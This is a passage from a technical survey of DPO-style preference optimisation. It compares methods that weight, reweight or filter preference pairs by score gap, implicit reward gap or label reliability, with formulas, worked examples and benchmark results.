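| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same, after training on helpfulness scores | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The comparison is reasonably fair because the researchers tried the same three learning rates for each loss and used the best one. But they also picked the best of up to four checkpoints by RewardBench score, which makes small differences less reliable. In the first row, the scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher than the regular loss on difficult chat comparisons and 2.7 higher on safety, but 1.9 lower on reasoning.

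Multiplying the loss and subtracting an offset use the same information but affect the model's updates differently. If the model already separates a "much better" pair by 3, an offset of 3 leaves the sigmoid factor at 0.50, whereas multiplying the loss by 3 gives a factor of 0.14. If the model prefers the wrong response by 3, the factor is 1.00 with the offset and 2.86 with the multiplier. The scaled loss therefore produces larger updates for serious mistakes and reduces them sooner for correct pairs, which is roughly how Wang, Bukharin and colleagues explain its advantage.

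They add that annotators make more errors on slight preferences, so wrong labels should affect the scaled loss less. Label quality itself also appears to matter. When they put back the tasks with widely spread ratings in an ablation, the best scaled model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, the same drop as switching to the regular loss.

The advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers used the three losses for DPO. The length-controlled win rates were 40.4% for regular DPO, 41.1% with the offset and 41.0% with the multiplier, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the scores were 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, in the same order. The multiplier version scored highest on MT-Bench, with 8.74 against 8.66 for regular DPO, but they had also used MT-Bench to choose checkpoints.

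Developers without graded human labels can use a reward model to weight each pair. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, multiply each pair's loss by R^α, where R is the difference between the two reward scores and α, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly R affects the weight. They trained Alpaca 7B and had three language models vote on responses to 300 test prompts. On Anthropic's dialogue data, weighted DPO won 41.7% of comparisons and lost 37.3%, or about 125 wins to 112 losses. On Reddit summaries, it won 49.7% and lost 42.3%, or about 149 wins to 127 losses. Both differences are small enough that chance alone could produce them.

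Weighting helped far more with RRHF, an older ranking method. The weighted version won 79.0% to 16.3% on the dialogue data. In that experiment, a reward model had ranked six responses to each prompt, so the weights and the labels should have agreed. RRHF also has no sigmoid factor to vary how strongly it trains on each pair, so adding weights may have had a larger effect.

For DPO, people labelled the pairs, and the reward model's preferences matched their labels on only 67.5% of test pairs. Where they don't match, R is negative and R^0.5 has no real value. The researchers improved the measurement by training a "difference model" that takes both responses as input together. It reached 71.5% accuracy, and DPO weighted by its output beat DPO weighted by ordinary reward scores, 47.2% to 40.2%. Human raters also preferred the difference model's version of RRHF, 45% to 39%, but they did not compare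 weighted with unweighted training.

*GapPO*, by Chang, Sun and colleagues (on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning), weights each pair by its score gap. A pair scored 4.8 against 1.2 gets twelve times the weight of one scored 3.2 against 2.9. The researchers report that models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters ranked responses better with GapPO than with IPO, SimPO and two other methods. They do not name plain DPO as a baseline, so the result does not isolate the effect of the weight. Their goal is accurate ranking, which a model can improve at without writing better answers.

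### Changing the temperature

Another way to reweight a pair is to change its beta. The gradient coefficient is β·σ(−u), and u also contains beta, so a larger beta raises the multiplier in front but makes the sigmoid factor shrink earlier. Setting the derivative with respect to beta to zero shows that a small increase in beta increases the coefficient when u is below about 1.28 and decreases it above that.

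Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, adjust beta once per batch:

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α(M − M₀)]

M is the batch's average implicit gap, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Beta is larger for a batch in which the model separates the preferred and rejected responses more widely than in earlier batches. The method also keeps only 80% of each batch, favouring pairs whose gaps are near the average.

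Wu and colleagues regard close pairs as informative and raise beta on high-gap batches to make those updates more cautious. Their intention is nearly the opposite of giving clear pairs more influence. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33% on human-labelled dialogue pairs. The same increase improved results when they replaced each rejected response with a small model's output, which widened the gap. Every pair in a batch shares one beta, so the rule cannot favour a decisive pair over a near-tie in the same batch.

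Setting a separate beta for each pair worked worse than setting one for each batch. On a mixture with 40% high-gap data, DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, the batch rule 34.9% and the per-pair rule 16.8%. Per-pair betas spread the implicit gaps further apart, which made the betas more extreme. The full method raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 51.5% to 57.1%, and adaptive beta without the filter reached 55.2%. At 410 million parameters, most of the gain came from the filter.

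*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) fits the case for decisive pairs better. It starts from a soft label p, the probability that response A beats response B. In the DPO formula, it replaces the probability of the chosen response with π(A)^p · π(B)^(1−p), and that of the rejected one with π(A)^(1−p) · π(B)^p. It does the same for the reference model. Taking logarithms and subtracting leaves the usual implicit gap multiplied by 2p − 1:

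loss = −log σ((2p − 1) · u)

coefficient = β · (2p − 1) · σ(−(2p − 1) · u)

When p = 0.5, the coefficient is zero for any u, so the pair contributes no gradient. The soft-label loss of Kim and colleagues instead pulls u back to zero for such a pair. When p is above 0.5, geometric averaging pushes the two responses apart indefinitely, as DPO does, but more slowly at first.

Shrinking most coefficients slows learning, so the method needs a larger beta than DPO. In one experiment, the method worked best with a beta of 0.3 and DPO with 0.1. At those values, a pair starts with more weight than under DPO only if p is above 0.67.

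The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model and used a larger one to supply the soft labels. They also built new pairs, because most labels in the popular datasets were above 0.95. On everyday planning tasks, the small model's answers beat GPT-4's in 72.4% of comparisons when it was trained with geometric averaging, 66.2% with DPO and 35.7% with the ordinary soft-label loss. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 19.8%, 16.2% and 16.1%. The model that supplied the labels also judged the answers, which may have inflated the win rates for all three methods.

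The poor result for ordinary soft labels conflicts with Kim and colleagues' findings. The geometric-averaging paper's explanation is that fitting preference probabilities is a different goal from writing good text. The soft-label model had the best average accuracy at predicting which response would win, but it wrote worse answers.

### Changing the offset by the model's own confidence

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, vary the offset from pair to pair without using recorded scores. Their method, γ-PO, treats a large gap in the model's own rewards as a sign that the label is trustworthy. It can be added to DPO or SimPO.

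At each step, γ-PO computes the model's gap for every pair in the batch and adds some gaps from recent batches, since a small batch may be unrepresentative. It then divides up the offsets so that their average stays at a chosen value γ₀. Each pair's share of the total comes from minimising

average of −log σ(gap − offset) + τ · KL(shares, equal shares)

An offset adds most to the first term when the gap is small. Minimising this term therefore shifts some of the offset from pairs with small gaps to pairs with large ones. The second term keeps the shares close to equal, especially when τ is large. After twenty rounds of updates to the shares, the method inserts the offsets into the loss and trains the language model as usual. The extra work lengthens training by less than 1%.

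The researchers generated five responses to each prompt and paired the one a reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They then compared SimPO with and without the varying offset:

| Base model | Length-controlled win rate, SimPO | With γ-PO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | With γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.3% | 55.4% | 31.5% | 37.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3% | 31.2% | 20.7% | 22.9% |
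| Gemma 2 9B | 70.9% | 72.0% | 55.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.3% | 39.0% | 59.0% | 64.8% |

All eight results improved, though three of the four differences in length-controlled win rate are less than two percentage points and the standard errors are about 1.4. The paper's headline gain of 4.4% is relative, not in percentage points.

It's less clear that the gains come from resisting bad labels. When Sun, Wu and colleagues randomly flipped a share of the labels for Mistral, γ-PO's lead over SimPO, averaged over three win rates, was 2.1 points with no flips, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20%. If the method worked mainly by giving wrong labels less weight, the lead should have grown. The offsets also stay close to γ₀ in practice, so each pair's coefficient changes only slightly.

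### Favouring pairs the model already ranks correctly

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, reverse an idea from computer vision. "Focal loss" concentrates training on examples that a classifier gets wrong. FocalPO plays those examples down by multiplying the DPO loss by a power of q = σ(u), the probability the model gives to the label:

loss = −q^γ · log q

coefficient = β · (1 − q) · q^γ · (1 + γ log q)

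FocalPO sets the exponent γ to 0.05. The last two factors are never above 1, so it does not raise any pair's coefficient above DPO's. It cuts the coefficient by about 1% at u = 2, 7% at u = 0 and 20% at u = −2. A pair at u = −2 still has six times the coefficient of one at u = 2, and the coefficient peaks near u = −2.3, where the model has the order wrong. FocalPO is therefore closer to DPO with a limit on the weight of pairs the model ranks badly wrong than to a method that favours correctly ranked pairs.

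On Llama 3 8B, FocalPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 54.7%, against 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO. On Mistral 7B, the rates were 22.5% for FocalPO, 20.6% for DPO and 21.5% for SimPO. Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse weighting, which emphasises misranked pairs, and it did worse than DPO. But they used an exponent of 1 for that test and 0.05 for FocalPO, so the reverse weighting was also much stronger.

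### Two pairs under each rule

The next table gives the gradient coefficients under each of these rules for the 6.1-against-6.0 pair and the 9-against-2 pair, with a base beta of 0.1. It shows them at the start of training and again when the near-tie has reached u = 0.3 and the decisive pair has reached u = 2.

| Rule | Near-tie, start | Decisive, start | Near-tie, later | Decisive, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
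| DPO | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.012 |
| Loss times 1 or 3 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Loss times square root of gap | 0.016 | 0.132 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| Loss times gap | 0.005 | 0.350 | 0.004 | 0.083 |
| Geometric averaging | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| β-DPO, pairs in separate batches | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| γ-PO | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| FocalPO | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.012 |

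The second row assumes that annotators called the near-tie "slightly better" and the decisive pair "much better". Geometric averaging uses Kim and colleagues' conversion from scores to probabilities. For β-DPO, α is 0.5 and M₀ is the average of the two gaps. For γ-PO, γ₀ and τ are both 1, which gives later offsets of 0.84 and 1.16. Values are mainly comparable within a row, because optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a change that scales every gradient equally.

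β-DPO, γ-PO and FocalPO treat the two pairs identically at the start, because they read the model's own gap and it is zero for both. Later, all three still give the near-tie the larger coefficient. Even a threefold weight on the decisive pair only brings the two close to equal. Among these rules, only geometric averaging and the weights based on the score gap keep the decisive pair ahead.

### When easy pairs have little left to teach

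The main objection is that a model soon learns the decisive pairs, after which extra weight on them is wasted. *AMaPO* (2025) argues that existing methods apply too much gradient to preferences the model has learned and too little to those it gets wrong. Some methods therefore give more weight to close or misranked pairs instead.

A pair weight multiplies the sigmoid factor rather than replacing it, which partly answers the objection. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* defines a pair's value during training as its utility gap times this factor, so a large gap stops mattering once the model is confident. How soon that happens depends on the weights. In the example above, if the weights are 3 and 1 and the near-tie stays at u = 0.3, the decisive pair's coefficient falls below the near-tie's when the decisive pair reaches u = 1.8. If the weights are the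 raw gaps of 7 and 0.1, this happens only at u = 5.1. The objection is therefore stronger against steep weights like GapPO's than against the mild ones in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

Liu and colleagues question whether giving harder pairs more weight would improve training. They cite *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, which found that DPO rarely corrects pairs the model ranked wrongly at the start, although it gives them the most weight. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that, of three ways to discard a fifth of each batch, removing the pairs with the largest gradients worked best. They suspect that many of those pairs had flipped labels. *Keep the Best, Forget the REST* takes the same reasoning further by discarding the most ambiguous pairs, the near-ties, altogether.

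A decisive pair can also be hard for the model. A judge may find it obvious that a correct proof beats a flawed one, while the model still ranks the flawed one higher. Weights based on recorded scores would increase that pair's influence, but γ-PO would lower its offset because the model's own gap is small or negative.

Part of the objection still stands, however. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* notes that a label of modest confidence can mean that both responses are good, in which case the pair may be more informative than one where a response clearly beats a bad answer. The paper's formula still gives such a pair a small coefficient, because p measures only how clearly one response is preferred.

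## Giving close pairs more weight, or a different use

The argument for favouring close pairs is that a model may still miss finer distinctions after it has learned the decisive pairs. If two programs both work but only one handles an empty input, a judge may score them 8.5 and 8, and the model may be unable to tell which is better. Such pairs also become more common as models improve, which Meta's annotators found with Llama 2.

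*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) explains statistically why mistakes concentrate among close pairs. A moderate error in the estimated scores can reverse the order of two nearly tied responses, but not of two that are far apart. The paper compares learning from the original scores with learning from evenly spaced scores in the same order, so that no two responses are very close. Even spacing gave much higher accuracy when data was scarce, especially on the pairs that had originally been closest, but the advantage shrank as the data grew. Close pairs therefore need more data. Giving them more weight is a poor substitute, because it repeats the same noisy label instead of adding a new one.

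Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, looked for overfitting in models that answer questions about images. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 90% of 180,000 pairs and sorted the other 10% into four groups by difficulty. During training, the implicit rewards stayed lower for the harder groups. They also report that ordinary DPO reduces hallucination but noticeably weakens a model's general abilities, and they attribute this weakening to overfitting on easy pairs.

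The difference in rewards is weak evidence of overfitting, because under the Bradley-Terry model a decisive pair should end up with a larger implicit reward gap than a near-tie. The researchers also measured the difference on pairs the model had not trained on, so the model had not memorised them. The loss of general ability is better evidence, although other features of the data could have caused it.

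Their remedy multiplies beta by a number between 1 and 2, which is larger for easier pairs. This slowed the growth of rewards on easy pairs and narrowed the difference between the easiest and hardest groups. But a larger beta also raises the gradient coefficient at first, so the easiest pairs start with more influence than the hardest. They have less influence only once u, calculated with the original beta, passes about 0.88.

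### MADPO: a weight from a reward model

*Margin Adaptive DPO* objects that β-DPO's shared beta can become negative on difficult batches, which would reverse the direction of training. The paper's own method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference pairs. It then freezes the reward model and uses it to weight each pair's DPO loss:

loss = −w · log σ(u)

w = σ(c · g) / σ(g) if g > −τ, and w = 1 otherwise

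c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + K · exp(λ(|g| − τ))), with K = (c_max − 1) / (1 − c_min)

Here g is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, so g is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label. The coefficient c is above 1 for close pairs, exactly 1 when the size of the gap equals the threshold τ, and below 1 for decisive pairs. The constant λ sets how sharply it changes. The next table uses one of the settings from the paper's experiments, with c_max = 2, c_min = 0.5, λ = 1 and τ = 4:

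| Size of the gap | c | Weight if the label agrees with the reward model | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.86 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Close pairs gain little weight, and an exact tie gains none. Close pairs whose labels contradict the reward model lose at least half their weight, which is a larger effect. If the true gap is 1, about 73% of labels should favour the better response. After weighting, those labels count as if they made up 87%, and the best implicit gap rises from 1 to 1.86.

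The paper proves in general that if the reward model is perfect and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best implicit gap for a pair below the threshold is c · g. For a pair above the threshold, a smaller c also lowers the best gap, but only slightly in this example, from 6 to 5.97, because contradictory labels keep their full weight above the threshold. The paper adds this rule because their weights would otherwise grow without limit. As with DPO, these targets are finite only when some of a pair's labels favour one response and some favour the other.

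Two further guarantees concern stability. The first is that the gradient is bounded, because the weight is bounded. The second is that errors in the reward model can change the loss on any pair only by a limited amount. One part of this limit shrinks as the number of pairs grows but rises with the number of parameters in the reward model, and another part does not shrink with more data. The second guarantee is therefore loose for a large network, and it covers the loss rather than the quality of the answers.

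All the experimental results come from one task, in which a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model had to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier gave each review a reward between −3 and 3, and the paper simulated annotators by adding random noise to these rewards. Each method trained on 10,000 pairs, and the same classifier scored the results:

| Training pairs | DPO | IPO | β-DPO | MADPO |
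|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviews written by the model | 1.62 | 0.35 | 1.67 | 2.23 |
| Half of each kind | 1.71 | 0.31 | 1.84 | 2.23 |
| One written by the model, one real negative review | 1.48 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 1.95 |

MADPO's lead was largest in the first row of the table, where both reviews came from a model already trained to write positively. The comparison somewhat favours MADPO because the table reports its best result from six settings and β-DPO's best from five, while DPO and IPO had one setting each.

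The results support amplification more than treating easy and hard pairs differently. A version that only amplified close pairs matched or nearly matched the full method. On the two datasets that included real negative reviews, results improved as the threshold rose, up to 10, the highest value tested. But no true gap in this task can exceed 6, so at thresholds of 7 and 10 MADPO amplifies nearly every pair, including the decisive ones. Much of the gain may have come from the reward model overriding noisy labels.

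### AMaPO: an offset for pairs that lag behind

The method in *AMaPO* takes the model's own ranking as its guide, so it needs no reward model, and adds an offset only where the model is behind. It starts from SimPO's loss, −log σ(r − offset), where r is beta times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. If μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of r in the current batch, then

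offset = β · exp(μ(μ − r)/s) if r is below μ, and 0 otherwise

This is the opposite of γ-PO, which gives larger offsets to pairs the model already separates well.

In practice the rule is close to a switch. With β = 3, μ = 1 and s = 1, a pair at r = 1.1 gets no offset and a sigmoid factor of 0.25, while a pair at r = 0.9, which the model also ranks correctly, gets an offset of 3.3 and a factor of 0.92. A badly misranked pair at r = −1 gets only slightly more, a factor of almost exactly 1. The rule also requires the batch average μ to be positive. If it is negative, the signs in the original formula reverse, and the offset goes to the pairs the model ranks better than average.

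The researchers tested two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and measured length-controlled win rates:

| Model | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.3% | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 26.8% | 32.1% | 34.5% |

It is less clear that the gains come from ignoring pairs the model has learned. Removing the rule that sets the offset to zero for such pairs lowered the base Llama model's win rate from 26.3% to 22.3%, but raised the instruction-tuned model's from 46.1% to 48.6%. γ-PO also improved on SimPO, by 1.1 points on Llama 3 8B and 1.9 on Mistral 7B, while AMaPO's gains on the instruction-tuned versions were 1.4 and 2.4. If two opposite rules help by similar amounts, the direction of the rule may not be the main cause.

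AMaPO improved ranking on RM-Bench, a test for reward models. In the test's hardest category, the better response has the worse style. The base Llama model ranked 15.0% of these pairs correctly after DPO, 23.3% after SimPO and 25.4% after AMaPO. Guessing would get 50%, so all three trained models still usually preferred the better-styled response.

### Training only on small implicit gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, go further and keep only the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit gaps, which they use to train a different model. They compute the gap for every pair in a dataset using a Llama 3 model that has already had preference training, together with its earlier checkpoint. They argue that DPO's coefficient is larger when u is small, and that the model is most uncertain about a pair when u is zero.

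They compared this with a random tenth, with the full dataset and with SDPO, which they describe as selecting pairs with large gaps and low reward-model uncertainty. After DPO training, an 8-billion-parameter model had these length-controlled win rates:

| Dataset | Smallest implicit gaps | SDPO | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 17.5% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
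| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.1% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Selecting pairs with small gaps beat SDPO on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 3.1 points, and SDPO never beat random selection. The differences from the randomly selected tenth are only about one point each, though they are all in the same direction.

The results for reward models were similar overall, with one large exception. Accuracy on reasoning questions with the Skywork data was 83.5% after training on all pairs, 63.4% after training on a random tenth, and 61.4% after training on the pairs with the smallest gaps. The amount of data therefore mattered far more than the choice of pairs for reasoning questions.

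Qi and colleagues rank gaps by their signed value, so the "smallest" gaps are the most negative, and a pair at u = −4 comes before a pair at u = 0. If the Llama model's ranking contradicts more than a tenth of the labels, which is plausible for a dataset as noisy as SHP, the selected tenth contains no near-zero gaps, only pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to their labels. The theoretical argument depends on gaps never being negative in well-labelled data, so it does not cover this case. On SHP, reward models trained on the lowest 5% of gaps reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10%. The drop may be due to the smaller amount of data or to a concentration of wrong labels among the lowest gaps.

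### Using near-ties as examples to imitate

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that near-ties are useful but argue that DPO is the wrong way to use them. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by recorded gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with DPO. Win rates fell as the gaps shrank. With the closest pairs, the model also learned more slowly and separated chosen from rejected responses by less.

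One suspected problem is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses. The loss depends only on the gap between them, which can grow while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it trains the model to imitate the chosen response and ignores the rejected one.

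Their method, MixDPO, switches between the two losses:

- if the recorded gap is 0.5 or more, the loss is DPO's −log σ(u)
- if the gap is below 0.5, the loss is minus the average log-probability per token of the chosen response

In UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs fall below the threshold. Training goes from the largest gaps to the smallest, so the model finishes DPO training before it starts imitating the near-ties. An unrelated method with the same name, *MixDPO* (2026), treats beta as a random variable and averages the predicted preference probability over its possible values.

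GPT-4.1 judged the answers in all three benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | DPO | SimPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, length-controlled win rate | 9.4% | 6.8% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 20.4% | 20.2% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench | 5.94 | 6.09 | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B, length-controlled win rate | 5.1% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 10.0% | 11.2% | 10.2% |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 5.14 | 5.34 | 5.55 |

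The gains in length-controlled win rate are well above the standard errors of roughly one point. The gain was larger still on an instruction-tuned Llama model, from 19.5% with DPO to 29.5% with MixDPO. But the base Llama model did worse on Arena-Hard with MixDPO than with DPO, so the improvement is less consistent than the paper claims. Pang and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for their own method, but used models released by other researchers as baselines.

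An ablation gives a fairer comparison. After the same DPO stage on the sorted pairs, the near-ties were used for more DPO, used for fine-tuning or discarded. Fine-tuning on them gave the best length-controlled win rate, and it also helped when IPO replaced DPO.

The benefit depends on using only a small amount of fine-tuning. Raising the threshold to 1 cut the length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. Raising it to 1.5, which sends about half the pairs to fine-tuning, cut it to 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. Fine-tuning on every chosen response, without DPO, cut it to 0.3%.

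The choice of pairs seems to matter too. In a robustness test, the researchers swapped the closest 10% of pairs with the next-closest 10%, so that DPO trained on the near-ties and fine-tuning used slightly clearer pairs. The win rate fell to 8.7%, a little below that of ordinary DPO. But the test changed both stages at once, so it can't separate the benefit of imitating near-ties from the benefit of keeping them out of DPO. Fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen responses would have been a cleaner control.

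Fine-tuning also discards the preference itself. When both responses are good, either is worth imitating, so a mistaken label does little harm. But the switching rule depends only on the gap, so it also trains the model to imitate the better of two bad responses. The experiments show that near-ties can supply useful text, but not that the model learns fine distinctions from comparing the two responses.

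### Three meanings of "hard"

These methods are all presented as helping with hard pairs, but they define "hard" differently. In MADPO and in Pang and colleagues' method, a pair is hard if its recorded gap is small. Qi and colleagues use a small implicit gap instead. AMaPO targets pairs where the model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

Suppose three pairs have responses of 200 tokens each, the reward model and the judge give the same gaps, and β = 0.1:

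| Pair | Recorded gap | Implicit gap u | Log-probability of chosen minus rejected | Method that treats it as hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3.0 | +25 | MADPO and Pang and colleagues' MixDPO |
| B | 7 | 0.1 | +12 | Qi and colleagues' selection |
| C | 4 | 3.0 | −20 | AMaPO |

Pair C has a large implicit gap but is still in the wrong order, because the chosen response started 50 behind in the reference model and training has made up only 30 of that.

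The distinction helps to reconcile two results on UltraFeedback. Pang and colleagues found that DPO did worse on pairs with small recorded gaps, while Qi and colleagues matched the results of the full dataset with a tenth of the pairs, chosen for their small implicit gaps. These results can both hold if the two groups picked largely different pairs, which would follow from the finding in *Less is More* that the two gaps barely correlate. But Pang and colleagues also found a clear relationship between recorded gaps and the DPO loss on held-out pairs, and that loss depends on the implicit gap. The overlap between the two sets of pairs may therefore vary with the dataset and with the model used to measure the gap.

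Definitions don't explain every disagreement, since MADPO gives close pairs more weight and *HelpSteer2-Preference* gives them less, even though both use recorded gaps. MADPO relies less on the labels being correct, because it uses a reward model to discount those that look wrong, while the multiplier in *HelpSteer2-Preference* relies on the annotators' own ratings. Label errors also affect methods that look for misranked pairs, since some of those pairs are mislabelled.

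## Weighting pairs by how likely the label is to be right

A label can be wrong even when the recorded gap is large. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on the pair scored 9 against 2, the worse response is recorded as the clear winner, and a method that favours clear wins gives that mistake more weight. *RE-PO* attributes wrong labels to careless or hostile annotators, inconsistent instructions and differences in expertise, all of which can affect pairs with large gaps as well as close ones. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels.

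Some researchers therefore estimate label reliability, the probability that a label is correct, instead of the size of the gap. They usually assume that annotators first choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that errors then flip some of the labels. This distinguishes cases where a judge honestly prefers the slightly worse response, as sometimes happens, from flips, which reverse whatever the judge preferred.

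### One error rate for all pairs

The simplest assumption is that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, with ε below one half. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses a soft label of 1 − ε for every pair:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(u) − ε · log σ(−u)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that this loss, averaged over random flips, differs from the DPO loss on the correct labels. Their robust DPO changes the sign of the second term and rescales the result:

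loss = [−(1 − ε) · log σ(u) + ε · log σ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this removes the bias, let L be the DPO loss for the correct label and L′ the loss for the reversed one. Before the division, a correct label contributes (1 − ε)L − εL′ and a flipped one contributes (1 − ε)L′ − εL. Correct labels occur with probability 1 − ε and flipped ones with probability ε, so in the average the L′ terms cancel and L is multiplied by (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L.

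The gradient coefficients simplify to

conservative DPO: β · [σ(−u) − ε]

robust DPO: β · [σ(−u) + ε/(1 − 2ε)]

With ε = 0.2, conservative DPO subtracts 0.20 from every pair's sigmoid factor, and robust DPO adds 0.33. As a result, conservative DPO widens the implicit gap u only up to 1.39 and narrows it beyond that, while robust DPO never stops widening it. Each method applies the same constant to every pair, so two pairs with the same gap get the same push even if one label is right and the other wrong. Like DPO, both methods push hardest on pairs where the implicit gap most strongly favours the response labelled worse.

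Robust DPO's correction therefore works only on average over many pairs. For a simplified linear model with d parameters, n pairs and a flip rate of ε, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the estimation error is at most on the order of √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε). Matching the bound for clean labels takes 2.8 times as many pairs when 20% of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are. The proof assumes that developers know the flip rate, but in practice they have to tune it.

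### Discarding suspect pairs

Liang and colleagues give each pair a weight between 0 and 1 and fix the sum of the weights at, for example, 80% of the number of pairs. For a given model, the total loss is smallest when the 80% of pairs with the lowest losses have a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Their method, ROPO, therefore alternates between training the model and dropping the pairs with the highest losses. Because weights can't be negative, ROPO can drop a pair with a flipped label but can't correct the label.

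Dropping high-loss pairs helps only if flipped labels have higher losses than correct ones, and the DPO loss separates the two poorly. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped, and 60% of judges would prefer the better response in each of two pairs, one with a flipped label and one with a correct label. Liang and colleagues prove that a partly trained model is certain to have a higher loss on the flipped pair only if its predicted probabilities are within four percentage points of their final values.

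They therefore add a second term, σ(−u), with α times the weight of the DPO loss, and set α to 14 in their main experiments. The factor that replaces σ(−u) in the gradient coefficient then falls from 1.00 at u = 0 to 0.59 at u = −2 and 0.31 at u = −4, while DPO's factor rises from 0.50 to 0.88 and 0.98. The new loss thus gives less weight to pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts.

When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset of Reddit summaries, Mistral 7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries fell from 63.0% to 49.6% with DPO, but only from 79.0% to 75.8% with ROPO. In their ablation on UltraFeedback, ROPO's new loss raised the win rate more than filtering did, although they call filtering the most effective part of the method. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rate was 82.7% with DPO, 86.3% with the new loss, and 88.1% with the new loss and filtering.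 A final step generates new responses to the discarded prompts and treats them as worse than the original ones. This step raised the win rate on unmodified data but lowered it slightly, to 87.7%, with 40% of labels flipped.

ROPO discards a fixed share of the data, however many labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared it with DPO on the Nectar dataset. With the original labels, ROPO won only 25.9% of comparisons, but it won 69.3% after the researchers flipped 30% of the labels. ROPO may therefore do harm when most labels are already right.

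### Reversing labels and neutralising ties

Cho and colleagues argue that a flipped pair still contains useful information if the model recognises the reversal. For each pair, their method, PLC-DPO, computes z, which is the implicit gap minus its running average, divided by its running standard deviation. It then divides a total weight of 1 among three possible states. Each state has its own loss:

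| State | Weight, before scaling to a total of 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | c₁ · exp(z/τ₁) | −log σ(u) |
| Flipped | c₂ · exp(−z/τ₁) | −log σ(−u) |
| Tied | c₃ · exp(−\|z\|/τ₂) | log(1 + e^\|u\|), which is lowest at u = 0 |

The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the initial preference among the states, and τ₁ and τ₂ control how quickly the weights change with z. Training starts with ordinary DPO alone, then mixes in the resulting loss, which gets more weight when one state clearly dominates.

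Subtracting the average gap can give the flipped state a high weight even when the model agrees with the label. For example, if the average gap and the standard deviation are both 1, a pair at u = 0.2 has z = −0.8. With equal constants and τ₁ = τ₂ = 1, the flipped state gets a weight of 0.71.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average, while the next-best method won 55.5%. On two of the four datasets it only matched DPO, but its advantage grew as labels got worse. On Nectar, its win rate rose from 50.0% with the original labels to 72.3% with 30% of them flipped.

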